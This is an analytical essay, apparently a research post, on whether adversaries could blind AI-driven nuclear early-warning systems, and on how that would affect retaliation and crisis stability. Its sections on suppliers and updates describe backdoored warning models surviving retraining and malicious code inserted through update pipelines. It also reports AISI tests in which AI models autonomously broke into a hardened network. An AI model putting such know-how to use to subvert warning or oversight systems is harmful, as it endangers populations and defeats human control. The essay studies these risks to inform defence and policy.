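An attacker who had fooled the infrared software would need a second method to fool the radars about the same missiles at the same time. Sodders reports that the upgraded American early-warning radars each cover 240 to 360 degrees and can detect missiles launched from land or sea.

Fooling the satellites alone could still help the attacker, because the radars detect missiles so late. On Blair's timeline, American missiles leave their silos 21 to 26 minutes after a satellite first detects the attack. If a radar made the first detection at minute 10, and officials followed the same steps at the same pace, the American missiles would leave at minute 31 at the earliest. The first Russian warheads would have exploded by minute 30. Officials would no doubt hurry, and a clear radar track of many incoming missiles would leave them less to discuss, but they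 would have at least nine fewer minutes to respond.

Some countries may not have this second check. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes as American policy the rule that two systems must independently confirm an attack. The researchers also report that China's military has worried about an undetected stealth attack since China's split with the Soviet Union, and that past failures left Russia's military afraid of missed attacks as well as false alarms. Both countries therefore have reason to want several separate sources of warning. The researchers say that Russia uses AI for data analysis mainly in early warning, but they cite a Reuters story about a nuclear-powered torpedo, so the claim is poorly supported.

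Software that combines data from all the sensors could undo some of the protection that separate sensors provide. Medeiros, a colonel who oversees the ground systems, told Sodders that older systems often kept each sensor's data separate and that FORGE will process it all centrally. If, for example, an attack has a 50 per cent chance of getting past the satellite software and an independent 2 per cent chance of getting past the radar software, it has a 1 per cent chance of getting past both. If one model processes both streams, and its flaw makes it reject the track whatever the radar shows, the chance rises to 50 per cent.

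Designers could avoid this by programming a combined system to raise an alarm whenever either sensor reports a missile, or by keeping the original radar display in front of a separate crew. A model that compares data from the two sensors might even be harder to fool, since a radar track with no matching infrared launch would suggest that something was wrong. Public descriptions of FORGE say that it will combine the data but not how it will handle conflicting reports from the sensors.

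### Suppliers and updates

An attacker who can change the warning software does not need to disguise the missiles. Avin and Amadae suggest that a state might try to supply components for its rival's military systems. It could also break into existing suppliers' networks. SciTec says it can now deliver improvements to FORGE continuously. Each one passes from a company's computers to a warning centre, and an intruder at the company might be able to add malicious code to it.

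Wehsener and colleagues note that many defence contractors are poorly protected. They cite the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, in which intruders hid malicious code in a software company's routine updates. They repeat cybersecurity experts' advice to assume that someone has already broken in, even to nuclear command systems.

Frequent updates also make tampering less reliable. An update could accidentally remove the attacker's change, or retraining could weaken a backdoor, although the one that Hu and colleagues planted survived retraining. To check that the backdoor still worked on the day of the attack, the attacker would have to trigger it or keep access to the network, and either could expose the plan. Discovery would also be dangerous because, as Wehsener and colleagues report, Russian doctrine treats any attack on Russia's nuclear command systems as a possible justification for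 using nuclear weapons.

### AI-assisted hacking

In 2019 Avin and Amadae warned that machine learning could reduce the effort needed for an attack until a system that had been "effectively secure" no longer was. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence of how far that effort had fallen. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* describes two OpenAI models that broke into a simulated company network with strong security, without human help. They succeeded in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

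*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test on the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. The network's designers had not planted any route in. Each model began with a connection to the network but no password, and AISI told it only its objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research computers. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them and built their own tools. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

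Progress has been fast. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on an easier, poorly defended network, succeeding in only three of ten attempts.

Zorz also lists AISI's caveats. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards. Automatic protection ran on the simulated computers, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer computers before reaching protected services, but a mistake in the router's settings let them skip that step.

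The models in the test could already send traffic to their target, but an isolated military network has no connection to the internet, so an attacker must gain physical access, as Avin and Amadae point out. A missile-warning system is also much larger and less uniform than the test network. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) cites an estimate that American nuclear command and control consists of more than 200 systems, and many of the older ones are analogue. A model would have much less information about equipment that exists in only a few military buildings than about Windows.

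Isolating a computer from outside networks does not fully protect it. The Stuxnet worm reached computers in Iran that had no outside connection, and updates, maintenance equipment and people still have to enter isolated systems. Avin and Amadae expect the core nuclear systems to be better secured than the systems around them, such as the satellites and the contractors' networks. Cheap, capable hacking models seem most likely to help an attacker against these less protected systems.

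To hide an attack, an intruder with administrative control would still have to make the software ignore certain launches while it continued to report everything else, perhaps for months. The AISI test ended when a model recovered an administrator's password data, so it measured only the first part of such an operation. A rival could also use the same models to look for weaknesses in its own networks and repair them first.

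### Whether people would notice

Crews, analysts and leaders are the last obstacle, and the evidence about how much they trust machines points in different directions.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organisation, ran a tabletop exercise in which officials and AI researchers played national security advisers during a crisis between four fictional countries. As the rounds went on, the countries used AI first to combine streams of data, then to support decisions and finally to help choose targets. One round included attacks on the decision-support system. Wehsener and colleagues found, without measuring the difference, that players trusted human sources more than machine ones.

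The players often asked how they could know that nobody had poisoned their data, especially when they depended on one system that combined several streams. Some were willing to leave the AI running during the crisis to see how well it did, but not to act on its advice. Wehsener and her colleagues thought the results would have been very different without the AI researchers among the players, because they knew which technical questions to ask. A real crisis meeting might not include any AI researchers.

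Such distrust helps more against a false alarm than against a hidden attack. An adviser who doubts a machine can question its warning, but if the software rejects the missiles, there may be no warning to question. The players also worried that people would misjudge when to trust a system. In a hidden attack, misplaced trust would mean believing a screen that showed no missiles.

People may also become less careful as they get used to AI. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton School research that found people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". Missile-warning crews have more training and more at stake than chatbot users, but they also see the same kinds of false track thousands of times. An article in War on the Rocks cites physicist Richard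 Garwin's concern that the warning system reduces the decision-maker's role "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors".

In September 2026 CNN reported a case in which human checks nearly failed. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. The intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to CNN details quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked at it more closely. They found that an analyst had prepared the report with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the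 cargo.

One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". The account rests on four anonymous sources, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Nobody has suggested that an adversary caused the mistake.

The episode is evidence that an AI error can get past an analyst and everyone who reads the analyst's report, and come close to causing military action. A deliberate error might do the same. But officials caught this one because the report called for a dangerous operation, which gave them a reason to check its source and enough time to do it. A missed missile launch would not prompt anyone to plan an operation. Unless a radar, another satellite or a suspicious operator gave the crew a reason to look again, it might not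 discover the mistake until the missiles exploded.

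## If early warning failed, could the attacker escape retaliation?

If the warning system missed the attack completely, the victim would learn of it only when the first warheads exploded. It would lose most of its silo missiles, but any submarines at sea could still retaliate. Blinding the warning system would therefore be nearly pointless against the United States, Britain or France. Russia and China would lose much more, because they depend more on land-based missiles and want to be able to fire them before an attack arrives. Even so, current estimates suggest that Russia could retaliate with a couple of hundred warheads, and China with a few dozen if it had loaded its missiles beforehand.

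### What a few minutes of warning protect

Silo missiles depend on warning more than other weapons do because they can't move. In *World nuclear forces*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) point out that one missile carrying several separately aimed warheads can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos. Leaders in a crisis may therefore feel pressure to fire first. They estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

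Warning helps mobile launchers if they have time to leave their bases. According to pimpale's blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, they are usually parked there in peacetime and go out on patrol when tension rises. A launcher that drove off at 40 kilometres an hour would be 13 kilometres away after 20 minutes, probably far enough to survive a strike on the base.

A few minutes of warning help bombers less. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that American bombers don't normally carry nuclear weapons, although about 300 warheads are stored at their bases. Crews might get the aircraft away in time, but the warheads would stay behind. Since 2019 crews have practised spreading the bombers across many small airfields in a crisis, to give an attacker more places to hit, but this takes longer than a missile's flight.

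Warning gives leaders time to reach an aircraft or a bunker, and to give orders while their communications still work. Submarines at sea can survive without warning if the attacker can't find them. Submarines in port are as easy to find as silos and much easier to destroy.

### A model of retaliation

A simple formula shows how much difference warning makes:

R = S[w + (1 − w)q] + B

R is the average number of warheads the victim can still fire. S is the number of warheads on silo missiles, and B is the number safe at sea. The variable w is the chance that warning leads to a launch before the attack arrives. This requires both detecting the attack and deciding to fire, so a country that always planned to ride out an attack would have a w of zero. If the silo missiles don't launch in time, a share q of them survives.

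The value of q depends on how accurate the attacker's warheads are and how many it aims at each silo. If each warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying a silo and the attacker sends two, the silo has a 9 per cent chance of surviving (0.3 × 0.3). Very low values are plausible. According to pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

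The table applies the formula to two invented states, with q set at 0.1.

| State | Retaliation if w = 0.9 | Retaliation if w = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 warheads in silos, 800 at sea | 1,164 | 840 |
| 100 warheads in silos, none at sea | 91 | 10 |

If the attacker blinds the state that has submarines, it prevents the launch of 324 warheads on average, but that state still launches 840 in retaliation. The state with only silos loses 81 warheads and has 10 left to retaliate with.

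The number of warheads the attacker avoids is S(1 − q) times the fall in w. B doesn't appear in that expression, so submarines don't reduce what a hidden strike would destroy on land, but they can leave the attacker facing so much retaliation that the warheads avoided hardly matter.

R is an average. With w at 0.9, R is 91, but the attacker would face 100 warheads nine times out of ten and about 10 the rest of the time. An attacker willing to accept retaliation by 10 warheads would still have to gamble that warning would fail, and successful subversion would remove that gamble.

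### Striking compared with waiting

The formula covers only half of the attacker's decision, because it leaves out what might happen if the attacker waited. Kent and his colleagues compared the danger of attacking with the danger of waiting in their 1988 study. The following year, in RAND's *First-Strike Stability*, Kent and Thaler developed the comparison into a general method for evaluating nuclear forces.

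A simplified comparison can use the same two invented states. Suppose each warhead destroys 0.5 per cent of whatever remains of the attacker's economy, so that R warheads destroy a share of 1 − 0.995ᴿ. The table gives the attacker's losses if it strikes first, and if it waits and the other state fires all its warheads.

| State attacked | Loss from striking first if all silo missiles launch on warning | Loss from striking first if warning fails | Loss from waiting and being struck |
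|---|---|---|---|
| 400 warheads in silos, 800 at sea | 99.8% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| 100 warheads in silos, none at sea | 39% | 5% | 39% |

Dividing the loss from striking first by the loss from waiting gives a rough measure of the temptation to strike first. A ratio of 1 means striking first saves the attacker nothing, and a ratio near 0 means it saves almost everything. The ratio is 1 for both states when warning works. If warning fails, it is 0.99 for the state with submarines and about 0.12 for the state with only silos.

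This supports both the view that secure submarines make blinding early warning pointless and the view that blinding it could be decisive against a country that relies on launching before the attacker's warheads land. But the ratio is based on the assumption that the attacker expects to be struck if it waits. In peacetime, the attacker could avoid any loss by doing nothing. Being hit by ten warheads would still be a catastrophe, even if the loss under the formula is only 5 per cent of the economy. A low ratio is most dangerous in a crisis, when leaders may think that war is coming anyway.

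Kent and colleagues also concluded that the types of weapon a country has, and where it bases them, affect stability more than the total number. They found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of 1988, but warned that cutting the number of weapons without basing them more safely could reduce stability. By the retaliation formula, a state with 1,200 warheads in silos and none at sea would have about 120 left after a hidden strike, while a state with only 600 warheads, all of them safe at sea, would still have all 600.

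### How exposed each nuclear state is

The next table applies the formula to five countries, using SIPRI's estimates for January 2026 and again setting q at 0.1. For Russia and China, the land figure includes mobile missiles parked at their bases as well as missiles in silos. China's figure covers missiles with intercontinental range and assumes that China has loaded their warheads. The table omits bombers and shorter-range weapons.

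The assumed number of submarines at sea is four of the 12 American submarines that normally carry missiles, two of Russia's 11, and one each for China, France and Britain. Each country's warheads are divided evenly among its armed submarines.

| Country | Warheads on land missiles | Warheads at sea | Retaliation if w = 0.9 | Retaliation if w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 400 | 323 | 687 | 363 |
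| Russia | 892 | 128 | 940 | 217 |
| China, with warheads loaded | 409 | 12 | 384 | 53 |
| France | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Britain | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

These results are illustrations, not forecasts. Nobody outside the governments knows the true value of w, and the number of submarines at sea changes.

In this example, a hidden strike would roughly halve the number of warheads the United States could retaliate with, but 363 would remain. The attack would also use many warheads. Kristensen and colleagues count 450 American silos, of which 50 are empty but ready for use. An attacker that couldn't tell which were empty, and aimed two warheads at each silo, would need 900 warheads to destroy 400. Russia's land-based missiles carry slightly fewer than 900 in total.

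The New START treaty, which limited deployed American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. The United States has enough warheads in storage to double the number on its silo missiles to 800. In the example, doubling them would add 364 warheads to the retaliation if w were 0.9, but only 40 if warning failed. It would also make each silo a more valuable target.

Russia keeps more of its deployed warheads on land, so it has more to lose if warning fails. In the example, its retaliation falls by 77 per cent. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russia's silo and submarine missiles can launch within minutes. In its 2024 nuclear doctrine, Russia lists "reliable data" on a ballistic missile attack among the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. This allows Russia to launch on warning but does not commit it to doing so.

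The figure of 217 would be too low if Russia had sent its mobile launchers out before the attack. SIPRI doesn't divide the land warheads between silos and mobile launchers, but if 200 of them were on launchers that the attacker couldn't find, retaliation without warning would rise to 397 warheads. If every submarine were in port and every mobile launcher at its base, about 89 warheads would remain.

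**China.** China is coming to depend more on early warning. Kristensen and Korda report that the US Defense Department believes China is adopting an "early warning counterstrike" strategy, similar to launch on warning. The department says China has at least three early-warning satellites, which can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably confirm the attack. The department also says China has loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields.

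In peacetime, however, China is thought to keep most of its warheads in storage, away from the missiles. SIPRI estimates that only about 34 may be deployed, and says even that figure is uncertain. If 12 of those were on a submarine at sea and 22 on land, China could retaliate with about 32 warheads if w were 0.9, and 14 if warning failed. Warning would make little difference because missiles without warheads couldn't retaliate even if warning worked.

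The gap widens if China loads its missiles in a crisis, as the table assumes. Retaliation then falls by 86 per cent when warning fails. Mobile missiles, which carry 188 of the 409 warheads, would help here too. If half of those 188 were on hidden launchers, China would have about 138 warheads left instead of 53.

If a rival blinded China's new warning system, China would have to ride out an attack, as it would have before it built the system. It could also be worse off than if it had never built the system, because it could have spent the money on submarines or mobile launchers, whose survival doesn't depend on software recognising an attack. It might also keep fewer of its existing weapons hidden if it came to trust the warning system.

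**Britain and France.** Neither country has land-based missiles, so w drops out of the formula. Britain always keeps at least one submarine at sea, carrying about 40 warheads. An attacker would gain nothing by blinding British early warning unless it could also find that submarine or stop it from receiving orders. A French submarine carries about 80 warheads.

Among the states with smaller arsenals, India has about 190 warheads and may occasionally send one submarine to sea with about 12 of them. Pakistan has about 170 and no operational sea-based missiles, and North Korea has about 60 and none at sea. Israel has about 90, of which perhaps 10 are for submarines.

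Unlike the invented state with only silos, most of these countries probably couldn't launch within minutes even with perfect warning, so w is already close to zero. Pakistan and Israel are thought to store their warheads apart from their launchers, as India has traditionally done. Their forces may already be vulnerable to a first strike, but subverting their warning software would not make them much more so. Too little is public about North Korea's launch procedures to say the same of it.

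Therefore, no nuclear state closely matches the model's worst case, in which every warhead is in a silo and the chance of launching on warning is 90 per cent. China comes closest during a crisis, but it also has mobile missiles and submarines.

### Whether the order would get through

The formula counts every surviving warhead as available. In practice, someone with authority has to order its use, and the order has to reach the crew. A hidden attack threatens both steps, because leaders without warning will still be in their usual places when the attacker's warheads arrive.

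Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that no valid order reaches the submarines or surviving silos. The state with 840 warheads left would then retaliate with 420 on average, but in any one war it would launch either all 840 or none. An attacker would have to accept an even chance of near-total destruction. If better planning raised the chance that no order gets through to 95 per cent, the submarines would deter much less than you would expect from their number.

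Russia appears particularly vulnerable to a strike on its leaders. Kristensen and colleagues report that only President Putin, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff are believed to have the briefcases used to authorise a launch. One of the other two must also sign Putin's order. A strike that killed all three might delay or prevent retaliation, unless Russia had secret arrangements for replacing them.

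An attacker could target communications without killing anyone. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* describes how a cyberattack might stop a launch order from arriving. It could also damage the weapons' software. Submarines are not immune, even though they have no internet connection.

Governments can prepare for the loss of their leaders. British prime ministers write sealed instructions for submarine commanders to open if they conclude that the government has been destroyed. New satellites could help too. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, expect that large constellations in low orbits could replace the few high satellites that now carry nuclear communications and warning data. Hundreds of satellites would be harder to disable than a handful.

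### What the first explosions would reveal

Setting w to zero means assuming that no silo missile launches before it is hit. But an attack on hundreds of silos is unlikely to hit them all at once, and the victim would learn from the first explosions of the attack that the warning system had missed. The explosions would also remove the fear of a false alarm, which might otherwise make a president hesitate.

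The president would have very little time to order retaliation. On Blair's timeline, at least five minutes pass between the president's order and the first missile leaving its silo. If the last silos were hit ten minutes after the first explosion, the president would have no more than five minutes to understand what was happening and give the order. An attacker would try to make the time between the first explosion and the last silo strikes as short as possible, and might aim the first warheads at the capital.

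Even a small chance of launching after the first explosions can matter to a state with no warheads at sea. If the invented state with 100 silo warheads had a 20 per cent chance of launching them in time, its average retaliation would rise from 10 warheads to 28. For the state with 800 warheads at sea, the same chance would raise the average from 840 to 912, which would hardly affect the attacker's decision.

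Faster missiles could also make warning less useful even when it works perfectly. Pimpale estimates that missiles fired from submarines near a country's coast could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while the country's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response. In Blair's timeline, the president is still being briefed at that point. An attacker with enough missiles that close could hit many missiles in their silos without fooling the warning software, so it would gain less from subverting an AI. But its submarines would have to get into position undetected, and the victim's submarines would still be at sea.

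### Missile defence against a thinned retaliation

Missile defence could make a hidden strike more attractive by intercepting the warheads that survive it. Pimpale puts the current American system at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If each were fired at a different warhead, they would stop about 24 on average, which would barely affect a retaliation of 840 warheads.

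The result is different for the state with only silos. If it launched its 100 warheads on warning, about 76 would get through. If a hidden strike left only 10, the defender could fire four interceptors at each. Each warhead would have about a 4 per cent chance (0.45⁴) of getting past all four, and the defender would have about a 66 per cent chance of stopping all ten. A defence that is nearly useless against the full force might therefore work against the few warheads that survive a first strike.

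These figures overstate how well the defence would work, because they rest on the assumptions that interceptors fail independently and that the incoming missiles release no decoys. A shared flaw could make all four interceptors miss the same warhead. Even on these favourable assumptions, the attacker would face about a one in three chance of losing at least one city.

In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (1990), Kent and Thaler extended their method to missile defence and concluded that nationwide defences on either superpower's side would generally erode first-strike stability, though a limited deployment might not. Even if a defence can't stop a full attack, a rival may still conclude that its owner is preparing to strike first and intercept the missiles that survive to be fired in retaliation.

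Much larger missile defences would threaten the protection that submarines provide. Pimpale argues that AI could cut the cost of research and manufacturing enough for a superpower to deploy thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space, perhaps in the 2030s. This is speculative, since nobody has built such systems. A rival would probably see a deployment on that scale and could respond by adding warheads, decoys or submarines. American defences are much smaller today, but Kristensen and colleagues say Russia's modernisation programme already seems partly a response to its leaders' long-held fear that American missile defence will one day undermine their ability to retaliate.

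## Would leaders act on a belief that they can fool a rival's AI?

A state that thought it could fool a rival's warning software would still have to decide whether to risk its survival on an attack without knowing if the deception would work. Blinding early warning could greatly reduce the retaliation from a country that keeps most of its missiles on land, but if the attempt failed, the attacker would face the full response.

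### How confident an attacker would have to be

Suppose a leader values a successful hidden strike at 10, a failed one at −1,000 and waiting at 0. If p is the chance of success, the average value of striking is

10p − 1,000(1 − p)

Striking looks better than waiting only if this is higher than W, the value of waiting. Rearranging gives

p > (W + 1,000) / 1,010

If W is 0, the leader needs to be more than 99 per cent sure. At 95 per cent, the average value of a strike is still −40.5, because a one-in-twenty chance of disaster outweighs a small gain that is very likely.

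If the leader thinks war is coming anyway, waiting no longer looks safe. With W at −500, the confidence the leader needs in the method falls to about 50 per cent.

A value of −500 could represent an even chance of a rival attack that causes a loss of 1,000. The table shows how the required confidence changes with the chance of attack.

| Chance that the rival strikes if the leader waits | Confidence needed to strike first |
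|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 25% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 25% |

Before acting, a leader needs to be about as confident of fooling the rival's AI as of keeping the peace by waiting. A crisis can lower the required confidence by making the leader more afraid of waiting, even if the flaw in the rival's software is unchanged and the leader is no surer of exploiting it. Horowitz adds, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, that time pressure pushes people towards quick, intuitive judgements, which are a poor way to distinguish 99 per cent confidence from 90 per cent.

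These values are invented, and the result depends heavily on what counts as success. Against a country with submarines at sea, a hidden strike could go as planned and still leave the attacker facing hundreds of warheads. If success were worth −900 instead of 10, no level of confidence would justify a strike when waiting was worth 0 or −500. A strike would be justified only if the leader thought the rival was more than 90 per cent likely to attack.

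A successful strike also depends on four conditions. The flaw must be real, it must still be there on the day of the strike, the radars and crews must not correct the AI's mistake in time, and the surviving forces must not retaliate. If each condition has an independent 90 per cent chance, the strike has a 66 per cent chance of success. That is far too low for peacetime but high enough for a leader who thinks war is more likely than not.

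The calculation also leaves out the rival's choices. Soper's *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar* proposes a model in which both states decide. It starts from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, but both die if neither does. Soper adds uncertainty by letting one or both players have a cyber capability that might stop the other's missiles before launch.

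### Reasons for an attacker to doubt its method

An attacker would have to test its method on a substitute for the rival's software, because a test launch would not reveal how the real software had classified the launch. It would need about 300 independent tests without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the method works at least 99 per cent of the time. That result would apply only to the substitute, and more tests would not show how closely the substitute resembled the rival's software.

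A routine update might also accidentally remove the flaw without the attacker knowing. If each update had a 10 per cent chance of removing the flaw, it would have a 28 per cent chance of surviving twelve updates.

An apparent weakness could also be bait. Computer security teams sometimes set up decoy machines to attract intruders and study their methods. Similarly, a warning agency might plant a false flaw in a decoy copy of its software to find out who was looking for one. If the attacker thought there was a 5 per cent chance of this, it could be at most 95 per cent confident that its method would work, which is too low for a peacetime strike in the example above.

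A state that revealed its method to see how the rival reacted would ruin the method. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, argue that a state can show off its missiles without making them much less useful, because its rivals have no good defence against them. A cyberattack, by contrast, usually depends on a weakness that the target doesn't know about, and revealing it helps the target fix it. If a government announced that it could blind a rival's warning software, the rival would check, replace or disconnect the software. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that states do better to use such attacks than to threaten to use them.

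Gartzke and Lindsay illustrate the problem with CANOPY WING, a secret American programme from the Cold War. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents about it, allegedly from a NATO source. The plans reportedly included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines. They admit that the details are sketchy. They reason that the Soviet Union would have been blinded only temporarily and, as it recovered, would have made much of the intelligence behind the attack useless. The United States would therefore have had only one opportunity, and a strong reason to combine the deception with a massive strike.

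All this should make a careful leader hesitate, but the same secrecy can make a crisis worse. The attacker has an advantage it can't reveal, while its rival still relies on a deterrent that is weaker than it realises. Each side may then expect the other to back down, and war could follow even if neither had planned a first strike.

### Why leaders may be overconfident anyway

Secrecy also limits how many people can check the method. A leader might hear about it only from the unit that developed it, whose members have spent years on the work and have had no chance to see it fail against the real target.

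Researchers have found other reasons to expect overconfidence. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reviews work suggesting that people often go to war because they feel too certain of the outcome. One scholar it cites argues that military organisations have incentives to be falsely optimistic about their campaigns. In experiments, people have tended to overestimate what cyberattacks can do and underestimate their own side's weaknesses.

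Horowitz describes a similar pattern in new technology. Users often expect more from it at first than it can deliver, and later there may be a "trust gap", when it works better than they believe. He is writing about militaries that use AI, but a state planning to attack a rival's AI could also expect too much of its attack. An adviser who trusted the published attacks on road-sign software would have made this mistake, because those attacks usually failed on commercial cars.

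A small error in a leader's confidence could have severe consequences. If advisers say a method is 99 per cent reliable but it is actually 90 per cent reliable, the average value of a peacetime strike is −91 rather than about 0.

### Wargames on hacking nuclear command

Schneider and her colleagues also tested how people behave when they think they can disable a rival's nuclear forces. They ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams in places including the US Naval War College, Stanford University, Norway and Argentina. The players included military officers, officials, academics and students. About 16 per cent described themselves as nuclear experts.

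Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and took control of the region. In the second, the neighbour had invaded, started moving its nuclear forces and was considering using them first. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario. Nobody played the neighbour, and the teams did not find out what their plans would have led to.

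The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. They gave some teams an exploit, a cyberattack on the neighbour's nuclear command system with a "high probability of success". It would stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. They told some teams that they had a vulnerability, meaning that the neighbour had the same kind of attack against them.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used its exploit in the second scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
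|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | None to use | 0 |
| Neither | 28% | None to use | 0 |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and every team that used them in the second had an exploit. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21 per cent was about six teams and 11 per cent about three, a difference that could easily be chance. The absence of nuclear use among all the teams without an exploit is harder to dismiss as chance.

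The players also seemed too sure that hacking would work. In the second scenario, more than 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Of the 43 teams that described a campaign against the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 included a cyberattack on its command system, and many combined it with air strikes or raids by special forces. Schneider and colleagues mainly warn that confidence in an exploit could lead to an aggressive conventional campaign, which could then become nuclear.

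This supports part of the fifth link in Geist and Lohn's argument. People who believed they could disable a rival's nuclear forces acted more boldly, and a few used nuclear weapons. The difference between the scenarios also fits the break-even calculation, since nobody used nuclear weapons until the neighbour seemed likely to use them.

The wargame provides much less evidence about whether leaders would come to hold such a belief. The researchers deliberately described an unusually powerful exploit, and they acknowledge that a real state is unlikely to have one. A leader planning to fool an AI would have to weigh the reasons for doubt that the game left out. The leader would also have less to gain, because the exploit in the game stopped the neighbour's weapons from launching, while a state whose warning software missed an attack could still retaliate once the first warheads exploded.

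### Experiments with AI

Two other sets of experiments involve AI, but neither tests a hidden strike. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports two crisis games held in 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. Researchers told one group how far a rival nuclear power had built AI into its military and intelligence systems, and left the other group uncertain. The players then responded to three rounds of provocation, unaware that the researchers had scripted the rival to escalate each time. By the third round, the rival had attacked their satellites, early-warning radars and airfields with conventional weapons.

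Knowledge of the rival's AI made no statistically significant difference to how the players rated the risk of nuclear escalation. But in the third round, players who were uncertain about the AI chose stronger conventional strikes. Players who knew more about it discussed spoofing or confusing the software that helped the rival's leaders understand the crisis, which they saw as a way to gain an advantage and slow the crisis down. This suggests that experienced people may consider deceiving an AI a moderate option, even though the rival might see it as preparation for an attack.

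The games had only 29 players, so they could easily have missed a real difference in nuclear risk. The researchers also didn't tell any players that they could reliably fool the rival's AI, so the games don't show how players would have used that ability.

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) studied whether AI makes a nuclear threat more persuasive. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In one version, President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks Russian forces there with missiles or aircraft, and keeps the final decision for himself. In the other, an AI will launch the weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect such an attack.

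The first study had 800 respondents. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon about 12 percentage points higher than those who read about a threat that left the decision to Putin. About 20 per cent of the automated-threat group strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9 per cent of the Putin group. The automated-threat group also thought an accidental launch was more likely.

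Schwartz and Horowitz then repeated the study with about 1,060 people and removed a line stating that a computer would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to defy the two threats was no longer statistically significant. In a third study, 117 members of the British parliament put the chance of nuclear use at about 40 per cent for both threats, but were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated one.

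In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. For the members of parliament, their 2025 results support only the claim about backing down.

The respondents had no reason to think that anyone could fool the Russian software. If NATO's leaders believed they could hide their aircraft from it, the automated threat might frighten them less. The studies matter to the hidden-strike argument mainly because they give governments a possible reason to connect warning software directly to nuclear weapons, which would make a flaw in the software much more important.

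Surveys may also exaggerate how people would behave in a crisis. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compares surveys with an online wargame called SIGNAL. It reports that tailored nuclear weapons, which are designed for more limited effects, made survey respondents more likely to escalate, but that this trend was weaker among players of the game. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental wargames on AI and nuclear decisions. A useful one would give players a method that might fool a rival's warning AI and measure how much evidence they wanted before relying on it.

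### If a state suspects that its warning has failed

The possibility of subversion could also frighten the state that depends on the warning system. That state might never learn whether its software had a hidden flaw, and even a false rumour of one could change how its leaders interpreted the absence of a warning.

Suppose that during a crisis, leaders think there is a 10 per cent chance that an attack is under way. They check a warning system that would miss only 1 per cent of attacks, and it shows nothing. Their estimate should fall to about 0.1 per cent. If they also think there is a 50 per cent chance that someone has subverted the system so that it would miss any attack, their estimate should fall only to about 5 per cent.

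Leaders who can't trust their warning system when it shows no attack might launch on weaker evidence, such as one unclear radar track, or even strike first. According to CSIS's *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, leaders who feared that a breach had left them unable to retaliate could be tempted to use their weapons before losing them.

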